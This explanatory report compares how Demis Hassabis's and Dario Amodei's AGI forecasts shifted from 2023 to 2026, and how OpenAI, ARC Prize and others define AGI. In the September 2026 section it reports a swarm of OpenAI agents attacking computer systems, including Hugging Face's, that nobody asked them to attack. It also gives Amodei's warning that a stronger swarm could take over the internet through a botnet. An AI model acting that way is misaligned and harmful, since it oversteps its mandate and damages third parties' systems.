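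The two-to-three-year window comes from a profile of Hassabis in WSJ Magazine, which named him its technology innovator of the year. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* quotes him as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Two to three years from late October 2026 is October 2028 to October 2029. Kanchwala writes that he "expects" AGI in that time, while InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, says he thinks it "may" appear by then.

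If Hassabis now expects AGI by October 2029, he has changed his mind. In June he thought AGI was as likely as not by the end of 2030, so in under five months he would have moved his 50% date at least fourteen months earlier. If he meant only that AGI may arrive by October 2029, his view has changed much less, because he had already called 2029 possible in May. His remark about updating favours the first reading, since he would be unlikely to say he was updating if he had only rephrased an old view.

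The profile apparently gave "three to five years" as his estimate from earlier in 2026. He may well have used those words somewhere that year, but he had also used them in January 2025. The change looks larger if measured from the longer windows from Davos, and smaller if measured from "around 2030".

| When he spoke | What he forecast | Target date | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, perhaps within a decade | By May 2033 | Possible |
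| February 2024 | Within the next decade | By February 2034 | "Wouldn't be surprised" |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | Probable |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 | Not stated |
| July 2025 | By 2030 | By the end of 2030 | 50% |
| January 2026 | Within the decade | By the end of 2030 | 50% |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036 | Not stated |
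| April 2026 | Within five years | By April 2031 | "Very good chance" |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | Expected |
| June 2026 | Around 2030 | By about the end of 2030 | 50% |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Expected or possible, depending on the report |

### The capabilities still missing

Hassabis has explained his dates by listing things that AI can't yet do. The list varies a little between interviews, but it nearly always includes continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed once training ends. If a user corrects the model, the correction is lost after the conversation unless the software around the model saves a note. In January 2026, Hassabis said that continual learning "has not been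 cracked yet", as Kantrowitz reported in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*.

Memory is a closely related gap. Developers have given models longer context windows, so models can take in more text at once, but they can still lose track of a long task. Hassabis wants better long-term memory and more efficient use of the context window. At Davos he also said he wanted systems that could learn from a few examples, as people often do.

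Planning over long periods depends heavily on consistency. Hassabis complains that models can solve a difficult mathematics problem and then fail at elementary logic. In a long task, such errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed about 90% of the time. An improvement in consistency that looks trivial in a chatbot can therefore determine whether an agent is useful for a month-long project.

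He also wants AI to come up with original hypotheses. At Davos he distinguished solving existing problems from producing new conjectures, which he thought much harder. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was an extraordinary achievement, but it answered a question that mathematicians had already posed, so it wouldn't settle this point for him. (His proposed "Einstein test" asks whether a system could make Einstein's discoveries from the knowledge available beforehand.)

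Finally, Hassabis told Semafor in May that AI would almost certainly need to understand the physical world to become AGI. He thought video-generating models might help, perhaps by letting a system plan in pictures instead of words. *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030*, Kostov's summary of an interview from around the same time, lists the physics of the world, memory, consistency and continual learning as still unsolved.

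Hassabis doesn't appear to have said that any of these problems were solved. He came closest with agents and coding, but told Semafor only that both were "starting to work". Learning from a few examples was on his Davos list but isn't on Kostov's, though an omission from a viewer's notes is weak evidence that the problem was solved. In the October interview, he still thought that consistent reasoning and original ideas would distinguish AGI from the models available then.

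### Dating breakthroughs that nobody has made

Hassabis named a year for AGI even though he was unsure what it would require. At Davos and again in London, he thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also allowed that making existing systems larger might be enough.

Forecasting a date can still make sense if such breakthroughs arrive at a roughly steady rate. If they come at random, once every three years on average, there is a 78% chance of at least one in the four and a half years from June 2026 to the end of 2030, and a 44% chance of at least two. Someone unsure whether AGI needs none, one or two could reasonably put the odds of AGI by the end of 2030 near even, after allowing some time to turn the ideas into a working system.

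The October window is harder to justify this way. In three years, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 63%, and the chance of at least two is only 26%. To expect AGI by October 2029, Hassabis would need to think that breakthroughs now come faster, or that fewer are missing than he thought in the spring. The rate of one every three years is invented, and a field with this much money and talent may well produce them faster. But his list of obstacles hardly changed between January and October, so most of the optimism must come from something other than a shorter list.

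### Why he brought the date forward

The reasons he gave in May were mostly about agents, which had become useful in people's ordinary work. He could imagine how much better they would be in another year. He told Axios that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. At Stanford he added that he had been convinced by several advances arriving together, earlier than he had expected, rather than by any single one.

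Recursive self-improvement could make a bigger difference. In May, Hassabis saw only a "soft" form of it, in which coding agents made human engineers much more productive, and said that systems were not yet improving on their own. All the leading labs were working on that, though. Faster research would bring the missing breakthroughs sooner, which is the best available argument for moving from 2030 to 2029 while still holding that the same breakthroughs are needed. But he doesn't make this argument in the accounts of the October interview, so it may not be what changed his mind.

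In April Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck, which was a reason to expect AGI later. In an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribes, he also argued that researchers had already got most of the gains from existing ideas. He therefore expected labs that could invent new algorithms to gain an advantage over the next few years. That would be good for DeepMind if he's right, but it isn't obviously a reason to expect AGI sooner.

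澎湃新闻 offers another explanation for the October forecast: progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. But it doesn't quote him making that connection. Isomorphic builds specialised systems for biology, which could do very well without bringing a system with every human cognitive ability any closer.

Hassabis has also admitted to choosing some of his words for effect. He told Axios that the singularity line was "a little bit provocative" and that he wanted governments and economists to prepare more urgently. In London, when Hall doubted that AGI would come by 2030, Hassabis replied that a longer wait would be welcome because society would have more time to prepare, but that people had to take seriously the chance that it would come sooner. Someone who wants to warn people has a reason to emphasise early dates. But in May and June he kept his estimate at around 2030 while his language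 became much more dramatic, so his choice of words does not seem to have affected his estimate.

He also doesn't seem to want AGI as soon as possible. At Stanford he said that he would ideally have built it in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that it might then have arrived ten years later. He said the success of chatbots made this impossible by turning AI into a product that companies could improve with money and engineering. His dates therefore depend on the race between labs continuing. He also said at Stanford that some of his peers were far too certain in their public statements, and that raising money might be one of their motives.

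## What has Dario Amodei forecast since 2023, and has his window moved?

In August 2023, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said that a system which still seemed like a generally well-educated person after an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years", or between August 2025 and August 2026. Six months earlier, Altman had declined to say whether AGI was near or far. Amodei's later forecasts are for something much more capable. Depending on which of them one compares, the target dates have either stayed the same or moved about a year later.

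### August 2023: an hour's conversation

Amodei said only that this could happen, and he first warned that the answer depended on the threshold. His date did not cover AI that threatens human survival, can take over most AI research, or seriously changes the economy. He said those thresholds might come at various times afterwards, though a few minutes earlier he had said he suspected that such thresholds would all come within a few years.

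Patel wondered how a machine could pass for an educated person without replacing many educated workers. Amodei gave two reasons. First, a system that is better than the average person at everything may still add little to AI research, which depends on perhaps a thousand experts who are far better than average. Second, companies take time to fit a new tool into their work, even when it is capable enough for the job.

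His main condition was that companies or governments didn't deliberately slow down for safety. He thought this was the most likely obstacle, because the money and chips for further scaling were within reach. He gave no probability for the educated-human forecast. But he had told the Senate the week before that AI might enable large-scale bioterrorism in two to three years, and when Patel brought this up, he said the chance wasn't 100% and "could be 50-50". If he had similar odds in mind for the educated-human forecast, it was still much bolder than most forecasts published at the time.

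### From an essay to an official forecast

Amodei's next date was for "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI. He means AI that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. A month later he told Lex Fridman that it would come in 2026 or 2027 if the recent trend continued. At Davos in January 2025, he said he was relatively confident that AI would be better than people at almost everything in two to three years, between January 2027 and January 2028.

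In August 2023, Amodei said "two or three years" for a machine that can carry on a conversation competently. Seventeen months later he gave much the same timeframe for one that is better than almost everyone at almost everything. He could have believed both forecasts in 2023, so the repeated timeframe doesn't by itself show that his date slipped.

In its March 2025 recommendations to the US government on AI policy, Anthropic forecast that by late 2026 or early 2027 there would be systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use the interfaces people use for digital work, and can interact with the physical world. If "late" and "early" mean the last and first three months of the year, this window runs from October 2026 to March 2027. It is the narrowest Amodei or his company has given, and it overlaps by less than three months with the one he gave at Davos in January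 2025. Patel read part of Anthropic's forecast back to him in a second interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*.

The official forecast, at least as Patel relayed it, was worded more firmly because it left out the much longer wait that Amodei had allowed for in October. One might expect an official forecast to be firmer than an interview, since colleagues have usually checked it, it can't be a slip of the tongue, and a company that misleads a government has something to lose.

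The belief behind it doesn't seem to have been any firmer, though. Amodei told Patel that the description of these systems came from "Machines of Loving Grace". He recalled saying there that powerful AI would come in 2026, maybe 2027, called this his hunch, and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. So the company's forecast looks like his hunch in more formal language, and shouldn't count as a separate opinion. He also remembered the essay as more definite than it was. It said "as early as 2026", which, unlike "2026, maybe 2027", could be right even if powerful AI came in 2035.

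### Early 2026: one to two years, or one to three

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further, and that there was a strong chance it would come very soon. He also warned that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. The 1–2 year estimate gives a window of January 2027 to January 2028, the same one he had given at Davos a year before.

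However, Amodei's earliest date had moved back since "Machines of Loving Grace", though he introduced the new window with the words "As I wrote", as though it were the old one. In October 2024, "as early as 2026" meant a wait of roughly one to two years. In January 2026, the same wait meant 2027 at the earliest. At Davos that month, on stage with Hassabis, he stood by 2026 or 2027 and said it wouldn't turn out to be far off.

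The February interview with Patel is the most useful source on his timelines because he gave probabilities. He put 90% on getting "a country of geniuses in a data center", his term for powerful AI, within ten years. He assigned half of the remaining 10% to disasters that could delay it, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. The other half was for the possibility that AI would master only tasks with checkable answers, like coding, and not tasks like planning a Mars mission or writing a good novel. Later in the conversation he put the ten-year figure at 95% or 99%, so these numbers are rough.

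His shorter forecast was a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that powerful AI would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. That means about even odds by February 2028 or February 2029. He said it hadn't arrived yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if it had.

The two probabilities are reasonably consistent with each other, though he presumably didn't calculate one from the other. Suppose that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't arrived already. A 50% chance within three years then implies a yearly chance of about 20.6%, because (1 − 0.206)³ ≈ 0.5. Over ten years, the chance of arrival is 1 − (1 − 0.206)¹⁰, or about 90%. If the 50% chance is for two years instead, the yearly chance is about 29% and the ten-year chance is about 97%, which is in the range he gave later.

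In June 2026 Amodei made his forecast conditional, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer". That implied a window of June 2027 to June 2028, which appears to be his latest for powerful AI itself.

### The extrapolation

Amodei's dates rest mainly on the scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably as developers add computing power, data and training. He told Patel that he still held a view he had written down in 2017, under the title "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Clever new methods matter much less, on this view, than a few basic ingredients:

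- the amount of computing power
- the amount of data, and its quality and breadth
- the length of training
- a training objective that keeps working as the system grows
- numerical stability, so that nothing breaks along the way

Researchers first saw smooth gains in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. Amodei said that by 2026 Anthropic was seeing the same pattern in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Scores on mathematics contests, for instance, rise roughly with the logarithm of training time.

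A logarithmic scaling law lets forecasters estimate a date. If every tripling of computing power adds the same number of points to a score, and the industry triples its computing power every year, the score rises in a straight line, which forecasters can extend to see when it reaches a given level. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that, if this roughly tripled each year, it might build 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. Tripling can't continue much beyond that because, as he acknowledged, the economy runs out of money. So if the line hasn't reached powerful AI by about 2030, it should start to flatten, and the method will be much less useful for predicting when AI will get there.

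Amodei himself described a gap in this argument in 2023. He told Patel that a model's average error in predicting text was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that it was very hard to say when a particular ability would appear. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to forecast than a given day. Powerful AI is a collection of particular abilities, so scaling laws don't show when a model will match a Nobel laureate.

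Amodei bridges the gap with a rougher trend, in which models went from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then began to do PhD-level and professional work. The next step, if there is one, is to surpass the professionals. This is a fairly persuasive description of progress, but it's hard to say how long the last step should take. The difference between a good doctoral student and a Nobel laureate may be much larger than the difference between school and university, or, for a machine, much smaller. Amodei said in 2023 that he had once expected the range between the least and most intelligent people to be narrow, but had found that models reach human level at different times in different skills.

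Patel put a better objection to Amodei in 2026. He said that people learn a job as they do it, whereas AI companies build special training environments to teach models to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. Models may lack whatever lets people learn, in which case companies are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed it was puzzling that models train on trillions of words, far more than any human reads, but he guessed that this didn't matter. He thinks of training as something between a person's education and the evolution that shaped the human brain, which would explain why it takes so much data. A trained model can take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, which he said could equal days of human learning.

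Amodei differs most sharply from Hassabis on continual learning, which Hassabis nearly always lists among the missing pieces. Amodei thought it might not be needed, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two anyway. His reason was that people had said models couldn't reason or write programs, and those barriers disappeared as models got bigger. Patel drew a different lesson from the same history, that every time AI overcomes a barrier, people notice another one that nobody was discussing before. Both are right about the past. Amodei's dates are reasonable if only a few barriers are left, but more would add years, and it's hard to tell how many remain because some may not have been noticed yet.

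### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei also expects AI to help build its successors. In 2023 he said AI systems would first make researchers more productive, then match them, and eventually do most of the work. He distrusted detailed models of this process because someone could be right about one thing and wrong about ten others.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that coding models were making Anthropic's overall progress perhaps 15–20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. A 20% speed-up shortens a 24-month wait only to 20 months. That is too little to explain why he expected powerful AI in one to three years when Hassabis was talking about 2030, but Amodei also expected the speed-up to grow quickly.

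By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025, according to a company post described by Fortune (2026). Research speeds up by less than that because coding is only part of the work. Amodei had pointed Patel to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the whole. If coding took half of a research team's time and became eight times as fast, the team would finish in 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the original time, which is about 1.8 times as fast. For the team to go much faster, AI would also have to speed up the other half, including choosing experiments and waiting for them to run.

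### Money, and the other reasons for delay

A chief executive's spending can be better evidence of his beliefs than his interviews. Patel pressed Amodei on why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if a data centre full of geniuses worth trillions of dollars was one to three years away.

Amodei answered that he was less sure of the revenue than of the technology. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If that continued, it would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But a data centre takes a year or two to build, so he would have to order it long before he knew what the revenue would be. If he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Powerful AI might also come in mid-2028 instead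 of mid-2027, and that one-year delay would be enough to ruin the company. Even after it came, he thought customers might take another year or two, or conceivably five, to start spending trillions on it.

This answer makes sense for someone who thinks the odds are about even, because nobody should risk a company at those odds, however large the reward. It would be a strange answer from someone who fully believed the date Anthropic had sent to the government eleven months earlier, which is another reason to give the official forecast no more weight than the hunch. The revenue trend held up fairly well. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion a year, after growth of about 45% in three months. Another quarter of growth at that rate would bring annualized revenue close to the $100 billion that tenfold growth implied.

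Amodei gives fewer technical reasons for delay than he did in 2023. He said then that scaling might fail because developers could run out of data or the available computing power might not be enough. The models' design could also be wrong, or training them to predict the next word could teach them too little about the rare words that matter most, such as the crucial ones in a difficult program. He thought all of these unlikely, but added, "We could hit a wall tomorrow." By 2026 he was mostly worried about wars, company turmoil and tasks that are hard to check.

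### September to December 2026: his own condition

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown for safety, the obstacle he had thought most likely in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

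His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but the incident prompted him to warn that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the internet. It would work through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That window runs from March to September 2027. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives only the early end of that range, "as soon as six months from now".

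The swarm warning is not a forecast of powerful AI, since a system could be superhuman at breaking into computers and mediocre at biology. But the essay should affect how we read the June forecast. In June, Amodei thought 12 to 24 months of work remained, which would leave 9 to 21 months in September. If AI progress doubled in speed that month, the remaining work would take four and a half to ten and a half months, and powerful AI would arrive between late January and late July 2027. The doubling is hypothetical, and Amodei didn't give a figure for "drastically". But if he meant anything close to a doubling, he either expected powerful AI sooner than he had said in June or was counting on a slowdown.

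So far the slowdown is slight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to research better ones, which Amodei called a small first step and an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how little this was. He compared it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if there were six more generations of Claude before AI became truly dangerous, which he thinks optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei hopes to gain a further year or two if other companies and governments go along, which would move his June window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

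Anthropic's investors may not want that. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, dates from 26 October, six weeks after Amodei wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, and that it would not pace itself alone beyond letting in outside evaluators. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the prospectus include no date for powerful AI. Amodei's November essay was also vague about timing. He wrote that "everything is happening faster" and that AI was passing human abilities in one domain after another.

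### Rolled, held or narrowed?

| When | What the forecast was for | Target date | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI that passes for an educated person for an hour | August 2025 to August 2026 | Possible |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | Possible |
| November 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 or 2027 | If the trend continued |
| January 2025 | AI better than people at almost everything | January 2027 to January 2028 | "Relatively confident" |
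| March 2025 (Anthropic) | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expected |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI | January 2027 to January 2028 | "Strong chance" of very soon |
| February 2026 | Powerful AI | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029 | About 50% |
| February 2026 | Powerful AI | By February 2036 | 90% or more |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI | June 2027 to June 2028 | Likely, if scaling continued |

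The two January forecasts have the same target dates, so his position did not change between them. The fairest comparison over a longer period is between November 2024 and June 2026, because both times he was extrapolating the trend to powerful AI. Over those 19 months, the middle of his window moved about 11 months, from the start of 2027 to December 2027. The window therefore moved by a little more than half the time that passed, and the wait until its midpoint fell from about 26 months to 18. The windows did not narrow much. Most are a year or two wide, and the only very narrow one came from Anthropic.

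An 11-month slip is within the year or two of error that Amodei allowed himself, and a forecast date can keep moving later without inconsistency. Someone who thought powerful AI had the same 20.6% chance of arriving every year could say "even odds within three years" in 2026, 2027 and 2028. Amodei, however, says that progress follows a smooth, predictable curve and has gone about as he expected. If so, each year should bring powerful AI about a year closer, but his forecasts have shortened the wait by less than that. The most likely explanation is that he can use the curve to judge the direction and rough speed of progress, but is mostly guessing how far away powerful AI is.

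If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of March 2027, the forecast Anthropic gave the government will have been wrong, but Amodei's own window from June 2026 will still have more than a year left.

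## Do the three mean the same thing by AGI?

The three mean different things by AGI, and none of their definitions is simply a stricter version of another. OpenAI's official definition is about the work AI can do, and Hassabis's is about the abilities of the human mind. Amodei avoids the word AGI and lists properties that describe a workforce more than a mind. A slow system that ran as a single copy but had the full range of human thought would meet Hassabis's definition but not Amodei's. A system that outdid Nobel laureates in most fields but failed at a few things any child can do might meet only Amodei's.

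### OpenAI's test: most economically valuable work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An economist trying to measure this would first have to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and whether "humans" means average people, people who do the job for a living, or the best of them.

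The charter doesn't exclude physical work either, and whether physical work counts can determine whether a system is AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of wages pay for work done at a computer, and that AI outperforms people at 80% of that work and at none of the rest. The AI is AGI if only computer work counts, but not if physical work counts too, because it then outperforms people at only 48% of all work, just under half.

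Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age to defining AGI by economic value at all. She said that what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and what societies choose to reward, and that the definition puts productivity above care and ethical judgement. Care and ethical judgement do count under the charter's test, since nurses and judges are paid for them, but only at their market value.

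A system could pass this test without being used outside the laboratory. It also wouldn't strictly need to be original, though research is economically valuable work, and Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that Altman has called inventing things that matter "a very AGI-like thing".

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to it, so Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to whatever came after them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that announcement to the clause's end.

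The charter's definition was too loose for a contract like this. In 2023 the companies privately agreed on a financial test, which The Information revealed in December 2024. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI didn't then expect its first annual profit until 2029.

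As a test of intelligence, this was poor. Alphabet made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, and nobody thought that this made its search engine AGI. But it made some sense as a contract term, because accountants can count profits and Microsoft had little reason to fear an early declaration. (Strictly, the systems only needed the *ability* to make the money, so the lawyers would still have had something to argue about.)

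The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel agreed, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end after 2030. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute the declaration.

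Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the incentive. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. OpenAI can now call a model AGI without asking a panel.

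### "An irrelevant marketing term"

Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it is very poorly defined. Information Age traces the "irrelevant marketing term" description to the first episode of Heath's podcast, an interview titled *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Sources published it on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra.

In the same interview he said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that many people would say current models qualified. He didn't think declaring AGI would be significant. He said OpenAI's staff talked much more about a continuous ramp of superintelligence than about whether they had reached AGI.

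In January 2025, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organisation, and said you could find people who would call each level AGI. That August he criticised the term again, calling it "not a super-useful term", according to a Fortune (2025) story about the industry's retreat from the word.

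But Altman still uses the term when it suits him. Weeks before the podcast came out, he told Heath that OpenAI would have an AGI-level system by the end of the year. He also kept AGI in OpenAI's mission statement when he rewrote the company's principles in April 2026. If the term is too poorly defined to matter, it's hard to see what would make his forecast wrong.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

Greg Brockman was less dismissive at the press briefing for Astra on 3 September. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had arrived in bits and pieces (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). He thought it was reasonable for people to call Astra the first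 AGI.

Brockman stopped short of an official declaration. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site. Siegler found the announcement flippant, and complained that AGI was supposedly here but his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

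Brockman also told reporters to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, compares Brockman's claim with a looser definition that OpenAI has also used, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson responded to that definition by asking which humans, and smarter at what. Brockman's claim is easier to defend under the looser definition than under the charter's, which at least requires a comparison with people at work.

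OpenAI has a benchmark for that comparison, GDPval, in which professionals judge a model's work against work by people in the same occupation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials. There may be an ordinary reason for this, but a GDPval score would have been much better evidence for Brockman's claim than the puzzle scores OpenAI advertised.

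### What ARC Prize found

Those puzzle scores came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and people could solve all of them.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

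Astra's score depends on the "harness", the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write from one move to the next, and it scored 62.7%. In a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. OpenAI could fairly object that human players keep their memories between moves. But the gap shows how much Astra depends on the harness for memory.

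The foundation called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people learn to do.

Jensen Huang, however, wrote that "AGI has arrived", though his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that these models run on. The consultancy Forrester agreed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and accused sceptics of changing the definition of AGI to something closer to superintelligence. Forrester had published its own criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, which is much better than choosing them after seeing the model. But a barely competent system wouldn't outperform people at most economically valuable work, so Forrester's AGI doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter.

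### Hassabis: everything the human mind can do

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. He uses the human mind as his standard because it is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. His definition is the broadest of the three because a system that lacks even one ordinary human cognitive ability doesn't meet it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied a similar standard when he told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

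Nobody has a complete list of human cognitive capabilities, which makes the definition hard to check. In July 2025 Hassabis suggested to Lex Fridman that testers could give a system tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then let a few hundred of the world's best experts spend a month or two looking for an obvious flaw. This seems a sensible way to test for breadth, though the experts would have to agree on which flaws count as obvious.

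His definition covers thinking, so it doesn't obviously require a robot body, though he has said that AGI would almost certainly need to understand the physical world. The definition also requires originality, which his Einstein test is meant to check. A system with knowledge only up to about 1901 would have to reach the results Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity, the equivalence of mass and energy, and the idea that light comes in packets.

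Almost no human could pass this test, so failing it can't show that a system lacks general intelligence and would be weak evidence of anything else. Passing it would be very strong evidence of originality. The test makes more sense if the standard is what human minds have managed at their best.

### Running the Einstein test

The experimenters would have to train a new model only on text from before the cutoff, because every existing model has been trained on text about relativity. Later text would be hard to exclude, since a scanned Victorian textbook may come with a modern preface, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Today's models are also trained to reason using recently written problems, so the experimenters would need new problems that contain no physics from after the cutoff.

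They would also have much less text to train on. Current models are trained on trillions of words, and far less than that survives from before 1901. If the model failed, the experimenters couldn't easily tell whether too little training text was the reason.

A 1901 cutoff is also slightly unfair because the model would have less evidence than Einstein did. His paper on light drew on measurements that the physicist Philipp Lenard published in 1902. Moving the cutoff to early 1905 would fix this, but would also give the model more of other physicists' work on relativity.

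A prompt that asked the model to reconcile the laws of motion with the laws of electromagnetism would give away much of the answer, because part of Einstein's achievement was to see which problem mattered. It would be fairer to ask only for the most important new idea in physics. The model would also have to choose its own best idea. If 10,000 copies of it each wrote a paper, and a physicist who already knew the answer picked the best one, the physicist would deserve much of the credit.

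The judges should also decide in advance what counts as a pass. By 1905 Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of the equations of special relativity, but they hadn't given up the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. A model that got as far as they did would have done something astonishing without matching Einstein. Even a clear pass would be only one success, so the test would be worth repeating with other discoveries and other cutoffs.

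### Amodei: a country of geniuses

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei called the term AGI imprecise and burdened with science-fiction baggage and hype. He told Fridman in November 2024 that it also suggests a single moment of arrival, whereas he expects AI to improve smoothly until it surpasses people and then keep improving. He compared this to computers in the 1990s, which kept getting faster without any one day when the "supercomputer" arrived.

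His own term still needs a threshold, or he couldn't give dates for it, but he has at least written down what it means. Amodei repeated the full list in January 2026. Powerful AI would have these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
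- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It does this work with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them alone, asking for clarification when a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design its own.
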